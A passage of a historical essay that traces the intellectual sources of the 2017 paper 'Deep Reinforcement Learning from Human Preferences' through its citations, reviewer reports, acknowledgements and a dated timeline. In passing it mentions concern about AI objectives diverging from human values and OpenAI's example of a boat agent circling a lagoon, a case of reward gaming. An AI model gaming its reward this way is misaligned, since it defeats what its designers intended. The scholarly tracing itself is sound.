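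The reference list might also show where the ideas came from, but the version in the proceedings doesn't have one. The paper by Christiano and colleagues takes up pages 4299 to 4307, and the ninth page breaks off in the middle of the acknowledgements. In the abstract on the proceedings' web page, Christiano and colleagues write that people judged about 0.1 percent of the agent's experience, but in the paper's own abstract they write less than 1 percent. Evidently more than one draft was in use, so a single missing sentence is weak evidence of what they thought.

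### What the citations are for

The current online version lists 45 works. The table sorts them by what the authors use them for.

| Use | Works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human ratings, rankings or comparisons | 17 | Akrour, Wilson, Daniel, TAMER |
| Algorithms, simulators and software | 8 | Trust region policy optimisation, MuJoCo |
| Learning from demonstrations, and similar methods at scale | 7 | Inverse reinforcement learning, Finn |
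| Human preferences outside reinforcement learning | 4 | Evolving pictures, designing animations |
| The rule that links rewards to choices | 4 | Bradley–Terry, Elo |
| Concern about misaligned objectives | 3 | Bostrom, Russell, Amodei |
| Deciding when a reward is worth observing | 1 | Krueger and Leike |
| A framework that the method fits | 1 | CIRL |

The totals show which literature the authors knew, but they are a poor measure of influence. Three works on misaligned objectives might be the reason the project existed, while almost any deep reinforcement learning team would have cited the eight on algorithms and software. Counting how often each researcher's name appears is an even worse measure. Abbeel co-wrote five of the 45 works, more than anyone else, including the one that introduced the algorithm for the robot tasks, but only one of the five is about CIRL.

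The paper's comments on each work are more informative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* describes two of Akrour's papers, from 2012 and 2014, as taking the "same basic approach". It says its way of getting feedback "closely follows" the 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, and explains why sampling starting states, as Wilson's method does, wouldn't work in its own, much larger environments. That level of detail suggests the citation was more than a courtesy.

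The paper gives other works far less attention. The conference version lists ten papers as examples of "a long line of work" on human ratings and rankings, but describes only two of them further. One of the other eight is a 2012 paper by Hiroaki Sugiyama, Toyomi Meguro and Yasuhiro Minami on using preference learning to control a dialogue system. In hindsight it is an interesting predecessor of RLHF for chatbots, but there is no sign that the 2017 team took anything from it.

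"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites earlier work in support of several design decisions. It describes its way of choosing questions as "similar to" that of Daniel and colleagues in 2014. To justify using policy-gradient methods with a changing reward, it cites a 2016 paper on imitation learning by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon. In their method, one network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's while the agent learns to make the two harder to tell apart, so the agent's reward changes throughout training. Training a policy and a learned reward together therefore had a precedent in deep learning outside preference-based reinforcement learning, Christiano's proposals and CIRL, though that work didn't ask anyone for preferences.

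"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites CIRL in its related work section, where authors commonly explain how their method relates to others. No design decision depends on that citation.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites three works on motive in a single sentence of its introduction, about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values: Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the 2016 safety agenda, and Stuart Russell's *Scientific American* article "Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?" The paper also cites Russell's 2000 paper with Andrew Ng on inverse reinforcement learning. The conference version omits CIRL, but it still cites Russell both as a source of the worry and as an inventor of one alternative to the paper's method, so a case for his influence doesn't have to rest on CIRL.

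### How the reviewers classified it

Two of the three anonymous reviewers who assessed the paper by Christiano and colleagues for the conference saw it as a small step within preference-based reinforcement learning. One called it a trivial extension that presented no major difficulties. The other found it "rather incremental" and hesitated to accept it because it wasn't different enough from earlier work, such as a 2016 paper by Christian Wirth and others. Christiano and colleagues cite that paper but don't discuss it, and compare their algorithm with Akrour's instead. None of the three reviewers mentioned CIRL.

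Reviewers have to judge what is new, so they compare algorithms and have little reason to ask about motives. Their reports are good evidence that specialists in 2017 recognised the method at once, but not of how the team came up with it. The judgement that scaling up was easy looks harsh, given how much of the older methods the team had to replace.

The third reviewer was more enthusiastic. This reviewer suspected that people comparing clips respond partly to value, meaning how well things are likely to go after the clip, as well as to the reward in the clip. That might explain why agents sometimes did better with learned rewards than with the true ones. If the reviewer was right, the contractors were judging partly by what they expected to happen next, despite their instructions, as trainers do in TAMER.

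### What the reference list leaves out

The 2017 paper cites none of the posts on Christiano's AI control blog. This isn't strong evidence against their influence, because the reference list includes books, a doctoral thesis and a magazine article but no blog posts. Even OpenAI's post about the boat that circled in a lagoon is missing, although Amodei co-wrote it and it describes the problem that the paper opens with.

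*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which three of the same authors (Leike, Martic and Legg) wrote with others seventeen months later, does cite the boat post and a 2017 work that Christiano wrote alone. They were writing about alignment as a subject, so its informal literature was relevant. The 2017 team was writing for a machine learning conference, where citing a blog post about hypothetical overseers would have impressed few reviewers. The only trace of Christiano's posts in the 2017 paper is its vocabulary, chiefly the phrase "human overseer".

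In their acknowledgements, Christiano and colleagues thank nine people for reading drafts. Two of them, Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, had helped develop the 2016 method that learned a reward function from an expert's scores, and had also worked on a 2017 paper about learning from demonstrations, which the team cites. The June version already thanks both men, so before publishing anything, the team had help from people who knew the academic field.

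This evidence fits two histories. The team may have read Akrour and Wilson at the start and built on their work, or it may have designed the algorithm first and heard about some of the older papers from colleagues who read the draft. The detailed comparison with Wilson's method makes a perfunctory citation unlikely, but a conscientious author could have written the comparison in the last week before the deadline.

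None of the nine people thanked co-wrote the CIRL paper or belonged to Akrour's or Wilson's group. This is weak evidence about where the ideas came from, because people normally thank those who commented on a draft rather than those whose ideas they used. The acknowledgements would also be unlikely to mention Christiano's blog, since he co-wrote the 2017 paper himself.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
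|---|---|
| 2009 | Knox and Stone introduce TAMER |
| 2011 | Akrour's and Cheng's groups publish the first preference-based methods |
| 2012 | Akrour's group publishes *APRIL*; Wilson's group has an expert compare short clips |
| 2014 | *Programming by Feedback* and *Active Reward Learning* appear; Christiano proposes approval-directed agents |
| About 2015 | Christiano proposes a learned evaluator in *Efficient feedback* |
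| June 2016 | The CIRL paper, the safety agenda and Russell's magazine article appear |
| August 2016 | CHAI receives its founding grant |
| December 2016 | NIPS includes CIRL and a workshop paper by Krueger, Leike, Evans and Salvatier |
| January 2017 | Christiano presents his plan for scalable AI control |
| 12 June 2017 | The first version of the 2017 paper appears |
| 13 July 2017 | The third version appears, with the remark about CIRL |
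| December 2017 | The conference version appears, without the remark |

Akrour's group had published the central cycle by 2011, so it can't have come from the CIRL paper, which appeared in June 2016.

The date of *Efficient feedback* is the least certain in the table because the copy on Arbital is undated. If Christiano wrote it after June 2016, CIRL could have influenced it, but his 2014 proposal would still predate CIRL.

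The dates allow Christiano to have learned the cycle from the academic papers, but they can't show that he did.

The order of events is more useful for individual components. Neither *Efficient feedback* nor the CIRL paper has people compare short clips. Wilson's group had used such clips in 2012, and the 2017 team credited that group in every version shown in the first table. The evidence of borrowing from academic work is therefore strongest for the clips. It is less certain for the choice formula, which the team could just as easily have taken from statistics or chess ratings.

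CIRL could have affected the project during the year between its publication and the first version of the 2017 paper. A review of the December 2016 conference on the Future of Life Institute's website listed CIRL among the papers relevant to long-term safety, and Leike had a paper at one of that conference's workshops. On his slides from January 2017, Christiano gave his affiliation as UC Berkeley, where CHAI had been running for about five months. But he already had his own reason to do the experiment before any encouragement from CIRL reached him.

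Russell's influence is harder to rule out, because it could have started much earlier. He was warning about machines with the wrong objectives by 2014, the year Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. A lecture or conversation from those years would not appear in a reference list.
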